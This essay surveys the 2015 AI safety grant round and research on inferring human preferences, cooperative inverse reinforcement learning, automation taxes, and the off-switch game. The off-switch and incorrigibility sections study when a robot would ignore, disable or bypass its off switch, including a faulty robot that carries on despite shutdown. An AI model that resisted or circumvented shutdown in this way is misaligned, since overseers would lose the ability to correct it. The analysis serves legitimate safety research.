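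Christiano proposed that a system should act as its operator would have acted if asked. He worried that supervising such a system would take too much human time, since an evaluator might need hours to judge a decision that a machine made in a second, so he wanted people to judge only the decisions that would teach the machine most. This still fails once the machine understands its task better than the evaluator does, much as a weak chess player may criticise a move that turns out to be right. For such cases, he suggested using a weaker AI system to help people judge a stronger one, and then using the stronger one to help judge its successor. He feared that each step might lose a little of what people valued, until the systems pursued goals that nobody would choose, as a large organisation can.

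By autumn 2016 the grantees had very different amounts of work to show. Evans had two papers, an unfinished online textbook and a survey in which hundreds of people guessed what somebody wanted and broadly agreed with his program. Veloso had two papers on robots that describe their routes, along with five invited talks. Kumar listed no papers for Webb or Christiano, only classes they had taught at a summer programme for gifted school students, which had itself received $88,050 from the same round.

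### The funder's review

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the round after a year and a half. The Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, a little over one per project, and 87 workshops. The workshop count is harder to interpret because it includes events that grantees only took part in. Open Philanthropy thought its money had added little to either figure, since the round would have gone ahead without it.

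Open Philanthropy tried to work out what its money had changed. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute, though the institute might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy also judged that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the grants. Eight further grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. These recipients would probably have done similar work without the money.

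These judgements came from people with a stake in the result. Daniel Dewey, who rated the projects, had co-written the "Research Priorities" and helped run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him. He had not examined the projects in depth and had little confidence in his ratings. Staff at the Future of Life Institute read the text before publication. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to protect their reputations, so outsiders cannot check most of its ratings against the work.

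Two of Open Philanthropy's findings were unflattering, which makes them more believable. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. It had also grown more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway, though it didn't say how many there were. The two findings may be connected, since a grant too small to pay for a new person is easiest to spend on a laboratory's existing work.

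Open Philanthropy also looked for effects on government funders. An official at the US National Science Foundation had contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for language like the institute's in a call for proposals from the foundation. These events can be traced to the letter, but not clearly to the grants. Open Philanthropy also believed that the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, "may be related" to the interest and press around the grant round, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. This guess deserves little weight, because the AAAI panel had already called in 2009 for machines that explain themselves, and a defence agency has its own reasons for wanting them.

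### From literal programs to InstructGPT

Ouyang's project was about programs that write other programs from a few examples. He complained that such tools were "truthful rather than helpful". A tool asked for a word starting with "a" might return "a", which meets the request but is useless. People do better because they assume that a speaker chose the words or examples for a reason. Someone who sees A, AAA and AAAAA will probably guess that the rule is "an odd number of As". "Any number of As" also fits, but a person teaching that rule probably wouldn't have skipped AA and AAAA.

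Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, turned this idea into a model. It starts with a literal learner, which sees a set of examples c and assigns each possible rule r a probability:

P(r | c) ∝ e^(−|r|) × e^(−βQ)

Here |r| is the length of the rule, Q is the number of examples that the rule gets wrong, and β sets how much each error counts. The learner therefore prefers short rules that fit. Next comes a model of a teacher, who chooses examples by how well they would lead the literal learner to the right rule, with a preference for few and short ones:

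T(c | r) ∝ [k(c) × P(r | c)]^α

The term k(c) is larger for smaller sets of examples, and a higher α means a teacher who sticks more closely to the best sets. The improved learner then keeps the preference for short rules but replaces the error term with the teacher:

P′(r | c) ∝ e^(−|r|) × T(c | r)

It considers how likely a helpful teacher would have been to give these particular examples if r were the rule.

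To find out how people teach, Ouyang and Frank asked 40 online workers to write examples for four rules, such as "exactly five digits" and "ends in s", and kept the data from 39. The workers mislabelled 6.6% of their examples. They often paired a correct string with a near miss, such as 12345 with 1234, to show where the rule stops applying. Ouyang and Frank then gave these examples to both learners. The improved learner did at least as well as the literal one, and in some settings far better, giving the right answer a probability of 0.8 where the literal learner gave it 0.25. The test was small, since each learner chose among only three candidate rules. The amount of computation also grows quickly, because the learner simulates a teacher who is simulating a learner.

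An author named Long Ouyang also led *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper in which OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback to do what users asked. There is little doubt that this is the same person. Ouyang's grant page and the 2017 paper give the same email address, and the paper acknowledges the Future of Life Institute's grant programme. His co-author on that paper, Michael Frank, worked in Stanford's psychology department, and the Stanford CoCoLab lists Ouyang among its former graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The speaker's biography in Scale AI's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022) describes InstructGPT's lead author as a Stanford PhD in cognitive psychology. *Long Ouyang*, a bibliography compiled from a database, lists both papers under one author.

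In both projects, Ouyang worked on much the same problem, the gap between what people say and what they mean, but he used different methods. In the grant project he built an explicit model of why a person picks certain examples. At OpenAI he and his colleagues used human feedback to train a large neural network. The grant evidently supported his work on this problem, but that doesn't show that it led to InstructGPT, or that OpenAI would have lacked a lead author without it.

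### Other grantees

Christiano was soon at OpenAI as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* calls him an OpenAI researcher and credits him with the term "informed oversight", the problem from MIRI's second agenda. He also began funding others. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 to independent researchers at $10,000 a month, more than twice what he had received two years before.

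Liang's project concerned models that perform well in testing but fail without warning when conditions change. Open Philanthropy followed it with $1,337,600, more than five times his first grant, to support Liang and three graduate students at Stanford for four years from July 2017. According to The Gradient's *Percy Liang on Machine Learning Robustness*, he later directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many uses.

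Grace's $49,310 went to AI Impacts, which she had co-founded to study when advanced AI might arrive and what it would do. Grace writes in *Katja Grace* that a paper she co-wrote became one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017. The Future of Life Institute later gave the project another $162,000 in general support, according to its *AI Impacts* (2023). Evans also stayed in the field, and in *Owain Evans* he describes himself as director of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. His 2025 papers include work on language models that begin to misbehave widely after training on one narrow task.

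These careers are a selective sample. Ouyang, Christiano, Liang, Grace and Evans account for five of the 37 grants, and they are easy to follow because they became well known. Some were committed to the subject before they received grants. Grace was a research associate at MIRI, and Christiano was writing about how to supervise machines more capable than people. A fair test of the grants' effect would compare all the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, but Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected proposals. Grant pages can show who received money, for what, and what they did next, but not what they would have done without it.

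### The narrower round of 2018

In 2018 the Future of Life Institute held a second competition and awarded $2 million, half of the amount it had set aside in 2015, to ten projects. All ten were about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could match people across most cognitive tasks. Open Philanthropy had given the institute $100,000, mainly to organise a call for technical research on the risks of advanced AI, which was probably this competition.

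The new focus kept only the long-term half of the "Research Priorities". It had no obvious place for office robots that explain their routes, trading algorithms or liability for self-driving car crashes. Webb's question about a fully automated economy might still have qualified, but nearer-term questions about wages and which jobs machines would take first would not. Work on human judgement fitted easily. Evans (2020) records a $225,000 grant with Andreas Stuhlmüller, his partner on the first grant, for *Factored Cognition*, which was about amplifying human thinking so that people could safely scale up AGI.

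The institute had reason to specialise in research on systems that did not yet exist, which few other funders supported. By 2018 DARPA was spending more on explanation research than a small charity could match, and economists had begun to study automation without the institute's help. But specialising meant that a single programme no longer brought together research on explanation, preferences and jobs, and researchers in these subjects increasingly had different funders and readers.

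## Theories of learning what people want from what they do

Stuart Russell's team and Owain Evans both used their 2015 grants to study inverse reinforcement learning. By the end of 2016 they had published several of the papers that later theorists built on or criticized. Most of the results are theorems that hold only under stated assumptions about the person, the machine and their surroundings. The assumption about human mistakes causes the most trouble.

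### Working backwards from behaviour

The usual setting has a finite set of states and a set of actions. For each action a, a table of probabilities P_a gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. A policy names one action for every state, and a reward function R gives each state a number. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads:

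V = R + γPV, and therefore V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

V and R are lists with one entry per state, P is the table for the actions the policy picks, and I is the identity matrix. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher value from any state. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the problem of finding an optimal policy for a given R, while inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding an R that makes a given policy optimal.

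Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Write a₁ for whichever action the policy picks in each state. They proved, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, that the policy is optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product of the second and third factors is V, so the condition requires that, on average, the states a₁ leads to are worth at least as much as those a leads to.

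If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so indifference is consistent with any behaviour. A constant reward also satisfies the condition, and doubling any reward that satisfies it gives another that does. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. To choose among the candidates, they looked for a reward that made the observed action beat the next best by a wide margin and that was small, with zeros in most states. These are sensible rules of thumb, but the observed behaviour provides no evidence for them.

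Observing people in more varied situations helps with part of the problem. A commuter who always takes the riverside road may like the river or prefer short journeys. If she moves to a town where the riverside road is the slow one, her next choice will show which explanation is right.

Another improvement is to drop the assumption that people always choose the best action. In the noisy-choice model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

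P(a | s) ∝ e^(αQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows, the chance of picking the better option approaches 100%. With α = 1, a person offered options worth 3 and 1 takes the better one about 88% of the time, but a person offered options worth 3 and 2.9 does so less than 53% of the time. Mistakes are therefore more common when the options are closer in value. Developers of chat assistants use the same formula when they train reward models on people's comparisons of two outputs.

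Noise makes behaviour more informative. A noisy chooser who cared about nothing would take every action equally often, so any regular habit is evidence against a reward of zero everywhere. The formula also gives ln[P(a)/P(b)] = α[Q(a) − Q(b)], so an observer who knows α can calculate differences in value from how often the person chooses each action. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that such an observer can recover the reward up to a constant, given the same person's behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Adding a constant to every reward changes no decision, so for practical purposes this solves the problem for people whose only failing is random error.

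### The doughnut and the vegetarian café

People also make systematic errors. Under the noisy-choice model, a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day appears to value smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) extended the model to include two such errors, false beliefs and impulsiveness.

In one example, a small town drawn on a grid has two doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. A simulated person called Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A perfect planner who wanted the café would have kept walking, and one who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the other doughnut shop, which was nearer to the start, unless they preferred the one Alice chose.

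The model represents impulsiveness by multiplying the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the degree of impatience. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it can make a person change their mind. If k = 1 and each step is one day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100 instead.

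The same arithmetic applies to Alice's choice of lunch. Suppose a doughnut gives 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, for a total of 2, and a meal at the café gives 6. When Alice is ten steps from the doughnut shop and twelve from the café, the doughnut feels worth 10/11 − 8/12, or about 0.24, and the café 6/13, or about 0.46. She therefore heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, two steps from the café, the doughnut feels worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café only 6/3 = 2, so she now prefers the doughnut.

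Evans and colleagues distinguish a "naive" planner like Alice, who does not foresee this switch, from a "sophisticated" one like Beth, who has much the same tastes but takes a longer road to avoid the doughnut shop. Their program uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each of many possible people is, given the observed route. Each possible person has particular tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and planning type. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. Beth may instead have taken the longer road to visit a noodle shop first, not knowing that it was closed.

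In one test the person visits the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model that doesn't allow for impulsiveness concludes that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The judges were close to evenly split, given a margin of seven points either way, so the result is better evidence that her visits were ambiguous than that the program was right.

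The judges' explanations depended heavily on what they already knew. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the person choose the café on two earlier days and rated temptation as the best explanation for the doughnut. People who had seen no earlier days, and who did not know what the person knew, more often wrote that she hadn't heard of the nearer shop or liked the second one better. The program ranked the explanations in a similar way. All of these experiments measured success against what other people would infer, and Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority.

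### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the method has a deeper difficulty than an incomplete list of human failings. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a "planner", a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense and all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

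Any R at all will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann give three splits that work for every policy:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks the worst action.

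More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, including on the riverside road in every possible town.

Scientists usually reject explanations like these because simpler ones exist. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π. A few lines of code turn π into any of the three odd splits, so these splits are among the simplest explanations available. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so a sensible account of a person is about as simple as one in which she wants the exact opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it.

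These results assume a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. The remaining step is to show that the sensible account is more complicated than the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this persuasively but do not prove it. They point out that a full account would have to state how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures and even within one person over time.

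People manage to read each other all the same. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which observation alone cannot supply. Evans and colleagues' program has such assumptions built in, because its list of possible people contains nobody who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. What an observer can learn depends on how much it assumes:

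| Assumption about the person | What behaviour then reveals | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about wants | Every reward function |
| Always chooses the best action | A set of rewards that fit | Which one, including zero everywhere |
| Errs at random, with known noise | The reward up to a constant, given varied enough observations | Whether the errors really are random |
| Errs through noise, false beliefs or impatience | Probabilities for combinations of wants and failings | Any failing not on the list |

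The theorem implies that a machine cannot learn human values from behaviour without prior assumptions about human psychology. A machine with reasonable assumptions may still learn a great deal, and the theorem does not estimate how large its errors would be. Evidence other than behaviour may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. Only her reasoning distinguishes the two motives, and using it as evidence requires knowing what each part of it refers to.

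### Teaching as part of the game

In the methods described so far, the machine only watches people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this approach. A robot that copies its owner's reward function will try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should get coffee for its owner. And a person who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because an efficient demonstration doesn't show where the spare coffee is.

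Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced passive observation of the human with a game in which the human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Teaching and learning don't have to be programmed in, because both players get more reward when the robot understands θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information.

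In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Somebody who ignores the robot makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so that person would make two staples. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each, so that the robot makes 50 of each.

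Making one of each in the first round and 50 of each in the second gives a total reward of 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Making only staples in both rounds gives 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). The two are equal at θ = 41/92, and below that making only staples is better. The best policy is therefore to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

This theorem undermines the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that a person behaves as if the machine learning from her were absent. A sensible person who knows the machine is learning will behave differently, and a program built to assume natural behaviour will infer her preferences incorrectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested 500 random reward settings in a simulated navigation task, where teaching demonstrations beat expert ones on every measure. The teachers were also programs, so the test did not measure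 how well real people teach.

The best joint strategy also assumes that the players agreed on their policies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". The strategy is hard to compute too, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

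### The off-switch game

The same approach gives an answer to an old worry that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

The robot has a plan but does not know the plan's value to the human, U. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

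Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Deferring helps for the same reason that free information never hurts a decision maker.

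If the human judges wrongly at rate e, she allows the good plan with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. That beats acting only when e is below 0.4. More generally, if the plan is good with probability p, where p is above one half, deferring is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so the robot should defer only when e < 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the robot's chance of being wrong when it acts alone, it should defer only to people who err less often than it does. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

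Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which the human seldom slips when the stakes are high. With the robot's uncertainty in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the plan's true worth, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when the human's decisions track what is good for her. A confident robot gains by ignoring a human whose decisions are erratic. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where nobody would want to give the child an off switch.

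Designers should not make the robot as unsure as possible, because an underconfident robot constantly interrupts the human and does little for her. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They also noted that, in the game, the robot's only source of information is whether the human presses the switch. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself.

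Later versions of the game changed its structure but kept its central trade-off. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the human learns what the plan is worth from a chance event that the robot does not see. The robot again has less reason to defer when it is very sure what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises that version as artificial. It models the human's behaviour as a signal to the robot and assumes that her ability to reason is limited.

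### Robots with the wrong model

In every version so far, the robot's probabilities are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when a programmer makes an error. In his example, the human's parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has flipped a sign in the robot's software, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

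The faulty robot calculates a payoff of 2 or 54 for the risky action, depending on θ. Both exceed 1, so nothing the human could teach it about θ would change its choice. When θ is actually 1, the payoff is −50. This happens 5% of the time, so it contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. The highest possible payoff is 2, so the game has a negative expected value however well the human plays. An off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should carry on.

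The theorem of the off-switch game still holds, but one of its conditions fails. In the earlier example, the plan is good with probability 0.6 but the robot's model puts the probability at 0.99, so the robot ignores a human who errs 5% of the time. It gets 2 on average by acting, when it could have had 5.5 by deferring. People need an off switch most when the robot's model is wrong, and in that case its calculation is a poor reason to expect it to obey.

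Carey then let the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch. The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which raises the expected result to 0.9. This fails again if the robot can bypass the point where the switch works, because the faulty robot will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned otherwise works only if avoiding the switch reduces its reward, and even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch brings the bad result back.

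Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought this was feasible but did not build one. MIRI, which had made corrigibility one of its topics in 2014, supported his work. His 10% error rate is an assumption, so the example proves that such failures are possible but gives little evidence of how common they would be.

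### Actions as signals

Misreading can also make a robot impossible to correct even when its software has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human places a third, then the robot places the fourth. One possible target has both new blocks beside the stack, and the other has one beside it and one on top.

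Suppose that the human wants both at the side and puts hers there. A robot that uses standard inference reasons that somebody with this goal would certainly do that, while somebody with the mixed goal would do it half the time. If it started with probability b for the side goal, it now has

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this comes to one third. The robot still acts on the mixed goal and puts its block on top. If the human had started on top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side. Either way it builds the wrong shape, and the human has no move that prevents it. This happens whenever b is below one third, and assuming a more rational human does not change it.

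Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to treat the person as a teacher, as Ouyang and Frank did for learning from examples. The robot considers a human who knows how a simple robot would interpret her. If she had the mixed goal, she would start on top, since that leaves no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean the side goal, and the robot's probability for it goes to 1. They proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible play in games where each goal has an action that identifies it and the human loses nothing by signalling. The proof takes the limit of perfectly rational players, and they tested the method in the same block game without human subjects.

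Other researchers had doubted such methods because people may not be teaching. Suppose that b = 0.2 again in the block game and the human ignores the robot. If she has the mixed goal, she starts at the side half the time, and the new robot then builds the wrong shape. This happens in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of games, compared with 20% for the simple robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the new robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. This reply is somewhat persuasive because a person can learn the new robot's convention after a few mistakes, whereas the simple robot has no convention to learn, but experiments are needed to show whether people do learn it.

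### Are preferences the right target?

All of these theories assume that a person has a reward function for the machine to find and serve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. A ranking can record that someone chose honesty over comfort, but not what honesty means to her or why it matters. People also hold values that they cannot weigh against each other, such as a career and a friendship, and giving each outcome a single number forces a comparison. They also argue that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They would have the people an AI system affects negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant,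 and would align the system with those standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann, who are on the other side of the debate, offer some support for this. They cite survey research in which changing the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. If so, a machine may be trying to learn a settled ranking that does not exist.

A defender of preferences could reply that a reward function can represent almost anything, including the wish that an assistant behave as a good assistant does. This is true, but it does little to support preferences in particular, because Armstrong and Mindermann's odd splits also show that some reward function fits any conduct. A better reply is that standards need interpretation too. An assistant bound to act "in the patient's interest" still has to work out whether this patient wants the doughnut or wants help refusing it. Role standards would narrow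 the question and tell the assistant when to respect a choice it thinks is a mistake, but the assistant would still have to infer what the patient wants.

Part of the criticism does not apply to the off-switch game, which needs only a person's judgement of whether one plan is better or worse than stopping, not a complete ranking of her values. If she cannot make that comparison, the game has no clear answer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* discusses this case, which it calls incomparability. The criticism is harder to answer for systems that serve many people. Like MIRI's 2014 list and "Concrete Problems", cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does not cover such systems, since its game has one human with one θ. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal at least gives everyone affected a part in setting the standard, though they would still have to agree on it.

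## Economic theory and forecasts of automation

Michael Webb's 2015 grant project was about the conflict between encouraging invention and taxing it to support the people automation displaces. According to Kumar's page on the project, the worry was that the more technology advances, the more governments may have to discourage further advances. Webb hoped that some path of taxes and subsidies would avoid this.

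### Paying for displaced workers

Suppose that every worker produces 1 and that machines have displaced a share u of the population. Each displaced person receives 0.4, and the government pays for this only by taxing wages. The tax must raise 0.4u from the 1 − u people who still work, so the rate is

t = 0.4u / (1 − u)

| Displaced share | Rate if only wages pay | Rate if machines' output pays too |
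|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 24% |
| 70% | 93% | 28% |

The wage tax needed to support displaced people rises slowly at first and then very fast, because each displaced person adds someone to support and removes a taxpayer. When 60% of people are displaced, the tax is also 60%, so a worker keeps 0.4 of the wage. A displaced person receives the same amount, so nobody gains by working. When more than about 71% are displaced, even a 100% tax would not raise enough.

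The last column assumes that machines produce 1 for each person they displace and that the government taxes this output at the same rate as wages. The required rate is then 0.4u, which cannot exceed 40%. The economy in this example is no poorer than before, and the wage tax fails only because it misses a growing share of output. A sales tax would also collect revenue from that share, since the machines' owners pay it when they spend. At 70% displacement, if people consume everything the economy makes, a 39% sales tax raises as much as the 28% income tax, with benefits increased to cover the higher prices.

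Taxing machines creates a new version of Webb's conflict, because investors build fewer machines if the government takes part of the return. Much of the later theory is about which taxes discourage this investment least.

### New tasks

The example also assumes that displaced people never find other work. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the "displacement effect"). The economy also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, and this "reinstatement effect" always raises labour's share of income.

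In an economy that spends equally on 100 tasks, with people doing 60 of them, wages are 60 when output is 100. If machines take over ten of the people's tasks, labour's share falls to 50%. Wages then fall to 55 if the machines raise output by 10%, and output would have to rise by 20% to keep wages at 60. If ten new tasks for people appear alongside the 10% gain, people do 60 of 110 tasks and wages return to 60. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces is therefore bad for workers, because it displaces them and adds little output.

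Using US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. They had argued in earlier work that the economy can correct itself, because automation makes labour cheaper, which encourages new tasks. This works only if machines do not become too cheap relative to labour, and nothing in their model implies that new tasks will arrive at any particular speed.

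Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked whether governments should influence which machines people invent. A government that could compensate the losers at no cost would have little reason to interfere. They found that when redistribution is costly, governments should discourage technologies that replace workers and encourage those that make workers more productive. Once labour has lost most of its value, however, making it more productive no longer helps much.

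### A temporary tax on robots

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) quantifies a similar idea. Its model has routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers but sees only each person's total earnings. Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and a non-routine worker $50. If the government supports anyone earning $800 a week, the routine worker qualifies with 40 hours of work and the non-routine worker with 16. The non-routine worker may well work less to collect the support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap, which weakens this incentive and lets the government be more generous.

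Rebelo and colleagues calculate that the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. Helping older routine workers does not change anyone's choice of career, because they chose their occupation before robots became cheap and cannot switch. Younger people can still choose, and generous support for routine work would discourage them from learning other skills. The plan depends on governments keeping to it, since each new government would have a reason to tax robots again to help the routine workers of its time.

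Their reasoning differs from that of Bill Gates, who proposed a robot tax to replace the tax revenue lost when routine jobs disappear. In the model, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no loss to replace. The exact percentages depend on how the model represents US wages and skills. The zero rate depends on the assumption that young people can learn work that robots will not take, which would fail if machines also learned the non-routine work.

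### Consumption taxes, then a tax on AI capital

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider machines that can do practically all economically valuable work, and divide the transition into two stages. In the first, people's labour loses importance but people still consume most of the economy's output. In the second, AI systems also absorb a growing share of output for purposes that do not benefit people.

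They begin with the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output:

R / Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With ε = 0.5 and α at one third, close to its present level, labour taxes can raise at most 50% of output. With α = 0.9, they can raise less than 10%. US governments collect about 25% of GDP in tax, so under these assumptions labour taxes could no longer raise that much once labour's share of income fell below about 29%.

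In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A constant consumption tax does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend, but a tax on investment returns does. If savings earn 4% a year, a 25% tax on the return reduces what a saver can spend by 1% after one year and by 25% after thirty.

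They make an exception for rents, meaning returns above what an investor needs in order to invest, such as monopoly profits or income from unimproved land. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging anything useful. But rents are hard to recognise, since a very high profit may be the reward for a risk that usually ends in a loss.

The same principles apply to proposals for taxing AI. A tax on AI services that consumers buy is a consumption tax and suits the first stage. A tax on computing hardware or factory robots discourages investment, so governments should use it at that stage only if they cannot tax consumption enough. If wages disappeared, the optimal consumption tax in the model would keep rising until everybody consumed the same amount. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a limiting case, because high rates encourage people to evade the tax or do untaxed work at home,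 such as washing up by hand instead of buying a dishwasher.

The second stage begins when consumption taxes stop working. In the 70% displacement example, suppose the machines' owners spend a seventh of the machines' output on themselves and reinvest the rest. The 0.28 that displaced people need must then come from wages of 0.3 and the owners' spending of 0.1. That takes 70% of the total, equivalent to a sales tax of 233%.

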